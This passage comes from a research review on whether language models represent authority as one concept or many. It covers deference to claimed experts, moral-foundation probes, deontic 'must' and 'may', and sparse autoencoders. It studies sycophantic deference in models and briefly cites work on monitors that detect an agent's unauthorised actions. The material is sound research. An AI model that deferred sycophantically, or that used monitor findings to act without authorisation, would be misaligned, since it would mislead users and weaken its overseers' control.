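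| Mistral-7B | 62.6% | 61.9% | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| OLMoE | 77.9% | 77.8% | 51.4% | 60.6% |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that models agree less with third parties than with users. But in the same results, a third party's expertise raises agreement by 6 to 11 points in all four instruction-tuned models. The three models without instruction tuning show no consistent rise.

Joswin's team offer three reasons for the conflict between the studies. Users can claim any expertise, so models may discount it. The introductions described skill without giving an institutional title such as "board-certified physician". The expertise also may not have matched the question's subject. The descriptions in the table are the same in both grammatical persons, so the table isolates the first reason. It shows that grammatical person explains part of the difference. Titles and matching subjects could explain why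 the effect of medical rank was so much larger, but nobody has varied them separately. Nor has anyone tested a user whose credentials are confirmed in the system message, which would show whether models discount the user or the unverified claim.

The evidence that models don't represent expertise at all is weaker than the behavioural result. Wang's team compared average activations at Llama's final layer. The averages for the three levels of expertise had cosines of 0.90 to 0.997 with one another and about −0.96 to −1 with the average for the bare opinion. Centring the data, a standard step in their method, would produce this pattern, because if four averages sum to zero and three lie close together, the fourth has to point the opposite way. The bare opinion also lacks the introductory sentence, and a difference that large can hide the smaller ones between a beginner and an expert.

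*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) fitted a direction on first-person statements such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic" and reports that steering with it has an effect, which suggests that models represent a user's expertise. A probe alone would be less convincing. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that a classifier using only the wording of conversations predicted users' age, gender, education and social status better than published probes that had served as evidence of an internal model of the user.

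### Separate directions with a large overlap

Two directions can have a high cosine and still affect behaviour differently. Kumar and Chopra fitted one direction to "According to the verified source, the answer is [X]" and another to "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is [X]". The cosines between them were 0.90–0.99, about as high as those between the levels of expertise above. Removing the directions had quite different effects on agreement with the wrong answer, shown here in percentage points.

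| Model | Source direction removed: source's claim | Source direction removed: user's claim | User direction removed: source's claim | User direction removed: user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −70 | −17 | −11 | −42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −78 | +8 | −9 | −16 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −64 | −37 | 0 | −34 |

At a cosine of 0.95, removing one direction leaves only √(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 31% of the other's length, so a fairly small remainder seems to have a large effect. Kumar and Chopra suggest that a shared component encodes an endorsement and a smaller one encodes who made it, though they haven't isolated either. The separation is incomplete, because in OLMo, removing the source direction weakened the user's influence as much as removing the user's direction did. The two prompts also differ in certainty ("verified" versus "pretty sure") as well as in who is speaking.

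Evidence from model weights also suggests a partial overlap. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) identifies 1,000 weights that support deference to users in Llama-3.1-8B and another 1,000 in Qwen2.5-7B. Setting them to zero also made the models less responsive to experts, reference works and tools, even when these were right. About a third of the weights were the same when the search was repeated using only claims from reliable sources, compared with 70–85% when it was repeated using new examples of deference to users.

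The shared weights might help a model adopt any asserted answer, no matter who asserts it. Shapira and colleagues found that in four newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, credible sources had more influence than the user, and the user had more than a neutral third party. To show that the shared weights represent standing, a study would have to find that removing them narrows those gaps, not just that it reduces deference overall.

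## Is respect for authority represented apart from other moral concerns?

The clerk who walked out on the warehouse manager defied an order, let down the colleagues who had to finish the count, and perhaps cheated an employer who was paying for the full day. A model that condemns the walkout might be responding to the defiance, the disloyalty or the cheating, or only to misbehavior in general. Two studies have measured how well models' activations distinguish these concerns. In both, authority is closest to loyalty and some distance from care. Both studies deal with authority as a topic, unlike the experiments on system messages and experts.

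### Authority as a moral concern

Both studies borrow their categories from Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that moral judgments draw on several distinct concerns, usually care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and sometimes liberty. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022) describes the authority concern as intuitions about deferring to legitimate authorities and people of high status. Its virtues include respect for tradition, and its vices include resentment of hierarchy.

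Psychologists often measure these concerns by giving people one-sentence scenarios, called vignettes, and asking how wrong the behaviour is. *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women* gives an example for authority, in which an employee tries to undermine all her boss's ideas in front of other people, and one for loyalty, in which an ambassador jokes abroad about how stupid their compatriots are.

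Moral Foundations Theory is contested. Supporters of a rival account, the Theory of Dyadic Morality, hold that moral judgments are based largely on perceived harm. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* supports this view by arguing that the evidence for Moral Foundations Theory is much weaker than its popularity suggests. If the dyadic account is right about people, a model trained on human writing might have a single direction for wrongdoing and represent insubordination as a kind of harm.

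### From vignettes to Reddit comments

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied seven base models, which have only learned to continue text, and the instruction-tuned version of each. The 14 models had 7 to 70 billion parameters. The team used about 200 vignettes for each of five moral concerns. GPT-5 mini wrote most of them in the style of published vignettes, and experts checked them. Another set described breaches of convention, which are odd but not immoral. At each layer, the team computed a direction for each concern by taking the difference between the model's mean activations on that concern's vignettes and on the breaches of convention.

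The team then tested the directions on Reddit comments that Trager's annotators had labelled by moral concern. If a model represents authority as a topic, comments about authority should lie further along the authority direction than other comments do. (The paper calls the comparison group "Social Norm" posts. The Reddit corpus has no such label, so these are presumably the comments that annotators considered non-moral.)

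Authority was the most separable of the five concerns in the base models, but its median AUC was only 0.611. That corresponds to a gap of about 0.4 noise units, compared with the 10 assumed in the earlier worked examples. Loyalty was the least separable, at 0.562. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the team picked the layer with the widest separation for each model and concern using the same comments used to calculate the AUCs.

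The labels may be part of the problem. Trager and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on their corpus, and its F1 score for authority was just 0.40. (F1 combines the share of flagged comments that really were about authority with the share of authority comments that were flagged, and a perfect score is 1.) Annotators often disagreed about what a comment expressed, so a low AUC doesn't prove that models represent authority poorly. Yu's team also read only the last token of each comment, which may carry little information about a moral point made several sentences earlier.

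Authority's lead over the other concerns may come partly from tone. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, the authority vignettes average −0.19 and the breaches of convention +0.01, a difference of about one standard deviation. The authority vignettes are the most negative of all, though Yu and colleagues point out that the five concerns aren't uniformly more negative than the breaches of convention. The authority direction may therefore include a good deal of general negativity, which would help it pick out angry comments about politicians.

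### Why authority and loyalty seem to coincide

To compare the concerns, the team projected comments onto directions that contrast two concerns, such as loyalty and authority. They then measured the distance between the two groups of scores, roughly how far one group would have to move, in noise units, to match the other. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this distance was 0.82 between authority and sanctity and 0.07 between authority and loyalty. Across the 14 models, the distance between authority and loyalty never exceeded 0.27.

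The smallest of these distances are about as large as chance alone would produce. Even if two groups have identical bell-shaped distributions, samples of *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> comments will differ by about

1.3 × √(1/*n*<sub>1</sub> + 1/*n*<sub>2</sub>)

The corpus has 598 comments whose majority label is loyalty and 1,047 whose majority label is authority, which gives a distance of about 0.07.

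Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of the 14 models, and sanctity was separate from the other concerns in 12. Moral Foundations Theory predicts instead that care and fairness form one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity form another. The team argues that pretraining and later alignment training both reward compliance, which brings fairness, loyalty and authority closer together.

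A simpler explanation is that Reddit users raise these three concerns in the same discussions. Counting the labelled comments by forum gives the following shares.

| Majority label | Share from discussions of US or French politics |
|---|---|
| Authority | 87% |
| Equality (half of fairness) | 73% |
| Proportionality (the other half) | 69% |
| Loyalty | 69% |
| Sanctity | 53% |
| Care | 48% |

The rest come from forums about everyday life, such as relationship advice. The team found authority, fairness and loyalty near one another, with care and sanctity set apart, as would be expected if a direction partly tracked politics. They used only comments with a single, confident label, so the shares in their sample may differ. Comparing concerns within one forum would show how much of the pattern remains.

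A small distance between comments also doesn't mean that the two directions are similar. Loyalty and authority vignettes differ a lot in tone (+0.21 against −0.19), so the direction that contrasts them may mostly capture sentiment. If Reddit users complain about traitors as angrily as they complain about rebels, that direction won't separate the comments, even in a model that clearly distinguishes disloyalty from disobedience. The comments are close together because the direction failed to transfer from vignettes to Reddit, and such failures are weak evidence about how many representations a model has.

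Yu and colleagues argue that their results support theories with several moral concerns over theories based on harm alone. But a single harm direction would also separate all five concerns from breaches of convention. Only comparisons between the concerns can show which kind of theory is right, and these support a distinction between authority and sanctity much better than one between authority and loyalty.

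### The angles between six moral directions

Measuring the angles directly does not require the Reddit comments. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes for six moral concerns, including liberty, in three small base models from the OLMo family. Each probe learned to distinguish sentences about one concern from neutral sentences of similar length, structure and topic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the sentences.

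The study distinguishes three possible patterns:

- **Collapse:** all the directions converge on one general signal for moral content, and their cosines approach 1.
- **Isolation:** the directions are perpendicular, with cosines near 0.
- **Integration:** the directions are distinct but share a component, so their cosines are positive and well below 1.

These patterns match the three candidate answers about authority, but they concern moral concerns instead of kinds of authority. In OLMo-2 1B, the mean cosine was 0.26, which indicates integration. By the earlier arithmetic, the shared part would be about half as long as each direction.

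Some of that sharing could come from the design, since all six probes contrast loaded sentences with neutral ones. To test this, Reblitz-Richardson built six more probes the same way for sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Another version contrasted non-moral concepts with one common set of neutral sentences.

| Six probes for | Mean cosine |
|---|---|
| Non-moral concepts, each with its own neutral sentences | 0.013 |
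| Moral concerns, each with its own neutral sentences | 0.26 |
| Non-moral concepts, all with the same neutral sentences | 0.53 |

The last row shows that a common neutral set can create a large shared component by itself. The moral probes used matched sentences instead, so the comparison with 0.013 is a fair test of whether the method creates an artificial shared component.

The comparison with tense and sentiment is a less convincing test of whether the shared part is moral, because tense and sentiment are unrelated, whereas care and loyalty are both moral concerns. Probes for six sports, each trained against matched sentences without any sport, would probably share a component too. Moral sentences are also emotional, and Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the shared part could represent emotional charge. Testing that would require matched sentences that are emotional but not moral, which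 the study didn't include.

The study also reports that the six directions span five dimensions at every layer of every model. Five is the maximum, because the method subtracts the average of the six directions before counting, which removes one dimension. Six random directions also reach five. The count therefore rules out a collapse into fewer dimensions, but it can't show whether the moral concerns are integrated or isolated.

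### Which concerns are closest to authority?

The average of 0.26 conceals some variation. These are the cosines between authority and each of the other concerns in OLMo-2 1B.

| | Loyalty | Liberty | Sanctity | Fairness | Care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7 | 0.329 | 0.324 | 0.298 | 0.292 | 0.188 |
| Layer 15 | 0.415 | 0.393 | 0.295 | 0.278 | 0.168 |

Authority is again closest to loyalty and far from care, and fairness is slightly closer to authority than to care, as in most of the models that Yu's team tested. These sentences don't come from political forums, so the mix of topics on Reddit can't explain the agreement. But a cosine of 0.33 or 0.42 between authority and loyalty is well below 1, so the models could still distinguish disobeying a superior from betraying a group. Sanctity isn't unusually isolated here, as it was in the Reddit result, so its isolation there may depend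 on the text or the models.

The liberty and authority directions have a positive cosine, which fits better with a representation of who has power over whom, whichever side is at fault. One liberty vignette describes a man who wrongly exerts control over his wife by forbidding her to wear clothes he hasn't approved, while the authority vignette describes an employee who wrongly resists control by undermining her boss. If the directions tracked whether a person ought to be obeyed, the two concerns might be expected to oppose each other.

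These differences between cosines are small, and the directions were fitted to very little data. Each probe has 2,049 parameters, fitted to 32 pairs of sentences. Reblitz-Richardson checked the stability of the directions by drawing 32 pairs at random with replacement, refitting the probes, and repeating this 200 times. From layer 6 on, the new directions had an average cosine of about 0.8 or more with the originals. But each sample contains, on average, about 63% of the original pairs, so the refitted directions will be closer to the originals than directions fitted to new sentences would be.

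A comparison with published vignettes is much less reassuring. Reblitz-Richardson used difference of means to find directions in OLMo-2 7B, both from the study's own sentences and from the vignettes. The two authority directions had a cosine of 0.07, the lowest of the six concerns. Directions for different concerns had an average cosine of 0.41 on the study's own sentences. So the authority direction from those sentences looked more like the typical direction for another concern in the same dataset than like the authority direction from the vignettes.

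Noise must explain part of the mismatch, since there were only five vignettes per concern. The method also used the same neutral baseline for every concern, which inflates the 0.41. Even so, neither direction can safely be treated as *the* direction for authority in that model. The vignette directions had higher cosines with each other, up to 0.62, but these don't confirm the earlier result either, because a shared baseline produced 0.53 for unrelated concepts.

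Authority also isn't the main thing that distinguishes moral sentences in these models' activations. Reblitz-Richardson grouped OLMo-2 7B's activations on moral sentences by similarity, without using the labels. The best result was 0.03 on a measure where 1 means that the groups match the six concerns and 0 means that they overlap no more than chance. A probe can find authority in these activations because it is trained with labels.

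### Does authority keep its direction in a dilemma?

A model might have an authority direction for simple sentences but represent complicated situations differently. To test this, Reblitz-Richardson generated 300 dilemmas that each set two moral concerns against each other. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the protocol would mean hours more agony. Reblitz-Richardson then trained a probe for each of the 15 pairs of concerns to distinguish that pair's dilemmas from neutral sentences.

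If a model built its representation of the nurse's dilemma entirely from care and authority, the dilemma's direction would lie in the plane of those two directions. At the best layer for each pair, an average of only 12% of a dilemma direction's squared length lay in the plane of its two concerns. For planes made from unrelated concerns, the average was 4%. The model therefore seems to reuse some of what it represents about each concern, but this accounts for only a small part of the direction. Much of the rest could reflect style, because the dilemmas are short stories and the original sentences are plain statements. When Reblitz-Richardson kept only the part of each direction that lay in the moral subspace, the dilemmas grouped with their related concerns.

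### What makes up the authority direction?

Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to break the moral directions into smaller parts, called features. At every fourth layer of four models, they selected the ten features whose directions had the highest cosine similarity to each concern's direction. GPT-5.1 described each feature from the web texts that activated it most, and assigned the feature a moral concern if it found strong evidence for one. Five human reviewers then checked the descriptions and assignments.

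Authority and care were the concerns that GPT-5.1 assigned most often. The authority features in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct include:

- definitions and hierarchies of roles, such as a company's organisational chart
- mandated guidelines, such as government rules on food safety
- rules that a higher moral or legal norm limits
- references to authoritative institutions
- polite, expert-style answers to questions
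- feedback like a teacher's

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the list also includes national governments and criminal justice.

This collection covers authority over action (food-safety rules) and authority over belief (expert answers). The underlying direction came from vignettes about moral violations, so the expert-style answers faintly suggest that the two kinds of authority overlap in the model. However, the most active text for the feature with those answers is advice about clutter, which may have more to do with a helpful tone than with expertise. Another "authority" feature responds to the word "assistant", as in "assistant professor". GPT-5.1 also had to choose from a short list of moral concerns, and authority is the natural choice for anything official.

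None of the listed features covers bosses, governments and experts together. This is consistent with "authority" being a loose collection of narrower concepts, though an autoencoder can also split a single concept into several features.

The team found no features that GPT-5.1 confidently assigned to loyalty, which they attribute to the limited sample of web text. Another possible explanation is that the loyalty and authority directions are similar. In that case they would have led to many of the same features, and GPT-5.1 could give each feature only one label. The published lists show each feature's label but not the direction that led to it, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

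### Steering answers to moral questionnaires

The team also steered each model along each concern's direction while the model filled in a moral questionnaire with a five-point scale, and measured how much that concern's score rose per unit of steering. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the slopes were 0.239 for care, 0.191 for fairness, 0.187 for sanctity, 0.081 for loyalty and 0.041 for authority. Authority was therefore the hardest concern to steer in this model, with less than a fifth of the effect of care, although it was the easiest to read in the base models.

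Steering with the ten SAE features instead of the whole direction had a larger effect in 17 of 20 cases and moved the authority score, which the whole direction had barely changed. The team suggests that alignment training hides compliance-related signals without erasing them, and that the features recover them. But the features also disrupted this model more. At the strongest setting in the main experiment, its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with at most 0.6 for the whole directions.

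Across all the models and concerns, scores rose roughly in proportion to the push in 68 of 70 cases. That is less impressive than it looks. A small push along almost any direction changes a score roughly in proportion to its size, and the team kept the layer with the steepest reliable rise. Many random directions might pass the same test. The team reports only the score that matches each direction, with no random direction for comparison, so a vector that made a model choose higher numbers on every question would also count as a success. (Reblitz-Richardson's steering of OLMo-2 7B did compare concerns and found larger effects on the intended one, but it also lacked a random control.)

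Another experiment used questionnaires from outside Moral Foundations Theory. The steering direction was the difference of means between care and authority vignettes. Steering towards care was expected to make a model value universalism and benevolence more, and tradition and conformity less. Including two broader scores, the change had the predicted sign in 64 of 84 cases (76%).

Those 84 cases are far from independent. One of the broader scores is the average of universalism and benevolence, and the scoring subtracts each model's average rating, so a rise in some values forces a fall in others. In effect, there are 14 tests, one for each model, and on any given score 10 or 11 of them came out right, compared with the 7 expected from guessing. This is some evidence that the direction affects related values, but it can't show that authority is responsible, because the direction also contains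 care.

The results for political ideology were worse. Conservatives tend to place more weight on authority, so the same steering should make models describe themselves as more liberal. It did so in four of the 14 models, made almost no difference in four others, and made six more conservative. The paper's main text nonetheless says that steering recovered the established link with conservatism. Its appendix attributes the weak result to having only one question and to training that discourages instruction-tuned models from stating political views. That training could explain the four models that barely moved, which were all instruction-tuned. But four of the six models that became more conservative were base models, which hadn't had that training.

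Even success on every questionnaire wouldn't show that the direction affects whose authority the model accepts. A model might rate tradition and obedience as unimportant while following every system message. Yu and colleagues measured the model's answers about values but didn't test whether steering changed whose instructions it followed. The Reddit comments and vignettes have the same limitation, because nobody in them gives the model an order.

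An experimenter could try the same steering on the French rule, adding the authority direction while the system message requires French and the user asks for English, then repeating the test with the rule and the request swapped. If the model followed the system message more often in both tests, and the loyalty and care directions had no such effect, a representation learned from stories about bosses would also influence whom the model obeys.

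## Do obligation, permission and prohibition share a representation?

The warehouse manager exercises a normative power to create a deontic fact, namely that the clerk may no longer leave. A model might represent all deontic facts in one system, or it might have unrelated patterns for "must", "may" and "must not". No published study seems to have tested this by examining a model's internal representations. The available evidence comes from models' answers and word choice, and from studies of their internals that address related questions.

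### Three relations from two facts

Deontic logic, the formal study of norms, writes O*A* for "*A* is obligatory" and P*A* for "*A* is permitted". An act is obligatory exactly when omitting it is not permitted:

O*A* ⇔ ¬P¬*A*

This relation is called duality. An act is forbidden when doing it is not permitted (¬P*A*). Two facts therefore settle the status of staying:

| Staying is | May the clerk stay? | May the clerk leave? |
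|---|---|---|
| Obligatory | yes | no |
| Forbidden | no | yes |
| Optional | yes | yes |

(Standard deontic logic rules out the fourth combination, in which the clerk may neither stay nor leave, though real rules sometimes produce it.)

A model with a unified deontic representation might store only whether an act may be done and whether it may be left undone. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, obligatory is (1, 0), forbidden is (0, 1) and optional is (1, 1). Going from optional to obligatory changes only the second number, and going from optional to forbidden changes only the first. The directions for obligation and prohibition would then have a cosine of zero, even though they belong to one system. The cosine would be −1 in a model that put all three on a single scale with optional in the middle, and +1 in a model that only detected strict-sounding language.

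Transfer to new wording is easier to interpret. An experimenter could train a probe to distinguish "The clerk is required to stay" from "The clerk is not required to stay", then test it on "The clerk is not allowed to leave" and "The clerk is allowed to leave". Staying is obligatory in the first sentence of each pair, but "not" appears in the second sentence of the training pair and the first sentence of the test pair. A probe that detects obligation should have an AUROC near 1 on the test pair. One that detects the absence of "not" should score near 0, and one that depends on the word "required" should score about 0.5.

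### Do models reason by these rules?

Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested five models on inferences of this kind. The models generally handled duality well, as when inferring "It is mandatory not to litter" from "You are not permitted to litter". Most did worse at inferring permission from obligation, which is also valid in standard deontic logic. Yet they tended to accept the equivalent inference that if something is not permitted, it is not obligatory.

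The wording explains some of this inconsistency. In one problem, GPT-4o had to judge whether "You can choose to take care of your health" follows from "You must take care of your health". It answered no, because a requirement leaves no choice, and many English speakers would agree. In logic, "permitted" covers both obligatory and optional acts, whereas "can choose to" fits only optional ones. A permission probe fitted on everyday sentences might likewise learn to detect "optional", and would then give obligatory acts a low score.

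The same study compared deontic inferences with *epistemic* ones, which concern what is certain or possible given the evidence. Without examples in the prompt, all five models did worse on the deontic set. GPT-4o scored 84% on the deontic set and 94% on the epistemic set, and Llama-3.3-70B scored 79% and 92%. But the deontic set had three extra patterns on which logic and ordinary judgment disagree. One is the inference from "You must tell the truth" to "You must tell the truth or lie". This inference is valid in standard deontic logic, and the models accepted it in many cases, but the benchmark counted acceptance as an error. The gap is therefore weak evidence that models handle the two kinds of inference differently.

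### One "must" or several?

Linguists have a similar dispute about words. "Alex must be at school" can mean that the rules require it, or that the speaker has inferred it from Alex's empty bedroom. On the linguist Angelika Kratzer's influential account, "must" has the same core meaning in both cases. It means roughly that something holds in every possibility that fits a certain set of rules or facts, and context determines which set. "May" means that it holds in at least one. Duality then follows for both duties and inferences, because if Alex is at school in every possibility, there is none in which Alex is elsewhere. The rival view is that "must" has several senses, much as "bat" can mean an animal or a piece of cricket equipment.

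If a model works as Kratzer's account suggests, going from permission to obligation should change its activations in much the same way as going from possibility to certainty:

*h*(required) − *h*(allowed) ≈ *h*(certain) − *h*(possible)

A separate component would record whether rules or evidence are relevant. If the model has several senses, the two differences should be largely unrelated. The four words need to be different, because using "must" and "may" for both rules and evidence would make the differences similar simply because the words are the same. Even a clear match wouldn't show that the model represents authority over action and authority over belief as one concept, since an epistemic "must" depends on evidence and not on who is speaking.

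In *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models*, Başar, Matusevych and colleagues (2026) tested the easier question of whether models distinguish the two readings at all. They averaged the activations at "must" or "may" into a prototype for each reading of each word, then assigned new examples to the closer prototype. On one dataset, where a preceding sentence made the reading clear, the three largest of their seven models (GPT-2, RoBERTa and Pythia 6.9B) reached 93–97% accuracy for "must" and 95–100% for "may". The other four models, which were much smaller, did far worse.

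Without that context, GPT-2 correctly classified 99% of the non-epistemic uses of "must" in another dataset but only 8% of the epistemic ones. Pythia scored 98% and 19%. Both models usually chose the non-epistemic reading, which is more common in written English. Both read from left to right, so they couldn't use the words after "must".

Both linguistic theories predict the good results with context, because even on Kratzer's account a reader has to work out whether rules or evidence are relevant. The activation at "must" carries information about earlier words, so the prototypes might only distinguish passages about rules from passages about evidence. Applying the prototypes for "must" to "may" would be more informative, but Başar's team didn't test this. Their non-epistemic category also combines obligation with permission and ability, so the results don't show how those three relate.

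### Obligations that appear with a word

Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, asked models whether sentences were deontic, both with and without "must", "should", "ought to" or "have to" added. Some sentences described everyday acts, such as "I play with the boy's cars". Others described people doing what their role calls for, such as a laboratory technician who keeps samples sealed until testing. The table shows how often five of the models answered yes.

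| Model | Everyday act | With modal word | Role | With modal word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2% | 98% | 6% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1% | 86% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen2-7B | 2% | 88% | 39% | 97% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1% | 89% | 90% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 54% | 98% | 100% |

In these results, only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini classify over 90% of everyday scenarios as obligations when a modal word is present, although according to the paper's abstract, models in general do so.

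A model that grasped obligation as a relation between a person, an act and a set of rules should give similar answers when the wording changes and the rules don't. The technician ought to keep the samples sealed whether or not the sentence contains "must". GPT-4o's answers depended almost entirely on the added word, which suggests that it was using a lexical cue. People are sensitive to the word too, but less so. When 100 people rated everyday sentences for obligation, adding "must" raised the average from 1.90 to 3.33 out of 5, while GPT-4o's average rose from 0.10 to 4.90. (The scales don't quite match, because the lowest rating people could give was 1.)

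Keywords alone don't explain the results for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma. When the sentences contained no modal word, both models answered yes to nearly all the role sentences and almost none of the everyday ones. They may have detected professional duties, but they may also have responded to the format, since only the role sentences came with a separate line of context.

The question of whether a sentence is deontic is ambiguous. "I must play with the boy's cars" does state an obligation, however odd, so calling it deontic is defensible. Park's team also asked whether a sentence mandates compliance in all cases. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini then answered yes for hardly any everyday sentences, with or without a modal word, though the word still affected some other models' answers. Giving the models four labelled examples and asking them to reason cut the average rate of yes answers on everyday sentences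 with modal words from 88% to 28%. In 110 stories where something like a family emergency got in the way of a commitment, modal words had no consistent effect on whether models answered that the person still had to comply. Modal words therefore strongly affect how models label a sentence, but they don't necessarily determine how models judge what someone has to do.

Adding "must not" to everyday sentences also produced many "yes" answers, from 59% to 98% depending on the model. Park and colleagues treat this as another instance of the same effect. But "must not" expresses a prohibition, which is also deontic, so "yes" is a reasonable answer. "Need not" would be a better control, because it contains a modal word but means there is no obligation.

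### How often models write "must"

Models also use these words less often than people do. *The Deontic Gap* (Hart, Allred and colleagues, 2026) counted "must", "should", "have to" and four similar expressions. In stories written from the same 150 prompts, people used them 25.7 times per 10,000 words, compared with 9.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 7.6 for GPT-4o. When giving personal advice or judging moral disputes, people used them about 50 times per 10,000 words, while eleven models ranged from 13.0 to 33.5.

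Models used "have to" less often than people did (1.7 against 5.3 times per 10,000 words) but "must" slightly more often (3.4 against 2.5). These figures are averages over two collections, one of narratives and one of answers to questions. Hart and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to the formal writing in models' training data.

"Must" and "have to" can state the same obligation, so a preference between them reveals more about style than about understanding. The counts also mix duties with inferences and leave out "may". They still matter for building probes, because researchers often have a model write their sentences, as Reblitz-Richardson did for the moral concerns. An obligation probe trained on such text might rely on "must" and do worse on human-written sentences that use "have to".

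### Moral, social and practical norms inside models

The closest study of model internals, *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026), compares kinds of norm rather than obligation, permission and prohibition. It tested 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on 227 pairs of phrases. One moral pair contrasts comforting a crying child with mocking one, and an etiquette pair contrasts greeting the host of a party with avoiding the host. Other pairs concern prudence, taste or the use of evidence, and some only describe good and bad things. Each model continues a phrase followed by "is" or "is morally". The study measures the model's preference by how much more it favours words like "acceptable" over words like "wrong" after the better phrase than after the worse one.

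The team had already picked out ten attention heads in each model that stood out on other moral pairs. With "morally" in the prompt, these heads carried the same share of the total effect for moral pairs as for pairs about other norms (a ratio of 1.00). Without the word, the ratio was 0.90. Replacing the heads' output with its average removed 23% of the preference on moral pairs and 28% on non-moral pairs. Steering gave a similar result. A direction computed from the non-moral norms also shifted moral judgments, and its cosine with the direction computed from moral pairs was 0.72–0.94.

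This is good evidence that models use shared machinery to judge by different norms, but that machinery seems to serve evaluation in general. The steering direction also shifted judgments about things like harvests. When the prompt didn't include "morally", the heads mattered as much for judging raffle wins and losses as for judging good and bad conduct. Being good also differs from being obligatory, since an act like comforting a stranger's child is good but usually optional.

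The models represent which kind of norm applies. Given a phrase followed by "is a matter of", they preferred the human annotators' category 81–92% of the time. But this information had little influence on the verdict. Removing the direction for moral words weakened the moral preference by 2–11% in seven of the eight models tested. The study didn't include legal norms.

Its SAE features show a keyword bias similar to the one in Park's experiment. The team selected features that separated moral prompts from neutral ones. When descriptive phrases ended in "is morally", as in "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally", these features were still 70–99% as active as on moral phrases. When "morally" was removed from the moral phrases, the features' activation fell to 1–33% of its previous level. An experimenter who looked for obligation features by comparing sentences with and without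 "must" could easily make the same mistake.

*The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) found that a linear readout of an AI agent's internals could distinguish an unauthorised action from the same action when authorised. However, monitors that read only text did about as well once the agent had written out its plan.

### The missing experiment

To test for a unified representation, an experimenter needs sentences in which no single word gives away the answer. Here is the status of *staying* in four of them:

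| | "to stay" | "to leave" |
|---|---|---|
| "The clerk is required…" | Obligatory | Forbidden |
| "The clerk is not allowed…" | Forbidden | Obligatory |

"Required", "not allowed", "stay" and "leave" each appear once with each status, so a classifier that only added up evidence from individual words would have an AUROC of 0.5. A probe that succeeded would still have to work on new acts and new wording, such as "It would break the rules for the clerk to go home." Adding optional cases ("The clerk may stay or go") would show whether the model represents two separate facts, a single scale or only general strictness.

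The next step is to change activations, since a readable feature may have little effect on the answer. *The Culture Within* (2026) reports that SAE features associated with a model's departure from a stated cultural norm predicted its response far better than they controlled it. A possible template is *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025), which used difference vectors for improbable, impossible and inconceivable events to steer models' text. An experimenter could compute a similar vector for obligatory against optional acts, then ask a question without modal words, such as "The clerk went home at five. Does the manager have grounds for complaint?" Steering towards "staying is obligatory" should make the model say yes. If the clerk stayed until closing time, the same steering should have no such effect. A vector for general strictness might make the model say yes in both cases.

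A last pair of sentences would test whether the model's representation of obligation depends on authority. "The manager says the clerk must stay" and "A customer says the clerk must stay" contain the same "must", but only the manager can create the duty. If both sentences move activations equally far along the obligation direction, that direction tracks what somebody has said. If the manager's order moves them further, the representation may depend on the speaker's standing. The experimenter could then test whether the directions for system messages or experts change the size of that difference.

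## Can sparse autoencoders show whether authority is one feature or many?

A list of labelled sparse autoencoder (SAE) features is weak evidence for any of the three candidate answers, because the number of features that respond to authority depends on the training objective and the size of the dictionary. Training can split one shared direction into ten features. SAEs still seem more neutral than directions fitted to an experimenter's categories, because they are trained without labels. The angles between SAE features and their overlap across tasks can provide evidence of a shared core.

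### What the training objective rewards

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic had released that year. Each SAE processes an activation *h* in two steps:

1. The encoder computes how active each feature is. For feature *i*, this is *f*<sub>i</sub> = ReLU(*w*<sub>i</sub> · *h* + *b*<sub>i</sub>), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.
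2. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction *d*<sub>i</sub> by that number and adds up the results, plus a constant: *ĥ* = *b* + Σ *f*<sub>i</sub> *d*<sub>i</sub>.

Training then adjusts the weights to make the following loss as small as possible, on average:

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ *f*<sub>i</sub> ‖*d*<sub>i</sub>‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on active features, and λ sets its strength. The penalty includes the length of each direction because the SAE could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every *f*<sub>i</sub> and doubling every *d*<sub>i</sub>. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) describes a simpler version that fixes every direction's length at 1, so the penalty is λ times the sum of the feature activations.

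Training on this loss keeps a feature if it helps reconstruct activations at a low penalty, whether or not the feature matches a concept the model uses.

### How one direction becomes several features

Suppose a model represents a physician's hint as the sum of a shared authority direction *c* and a medical context direction *s*<sub>1</sub>. The two are perpendicular and have length 1. An SAE can rebuild *c* + *s*<sub>1</sub> exactly in two ways:

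- **Two features**, one along *c* and one along *s*<sub>1</sub>, each with an activation of 1. The penalty is 1 + 1 = 2, times λ.
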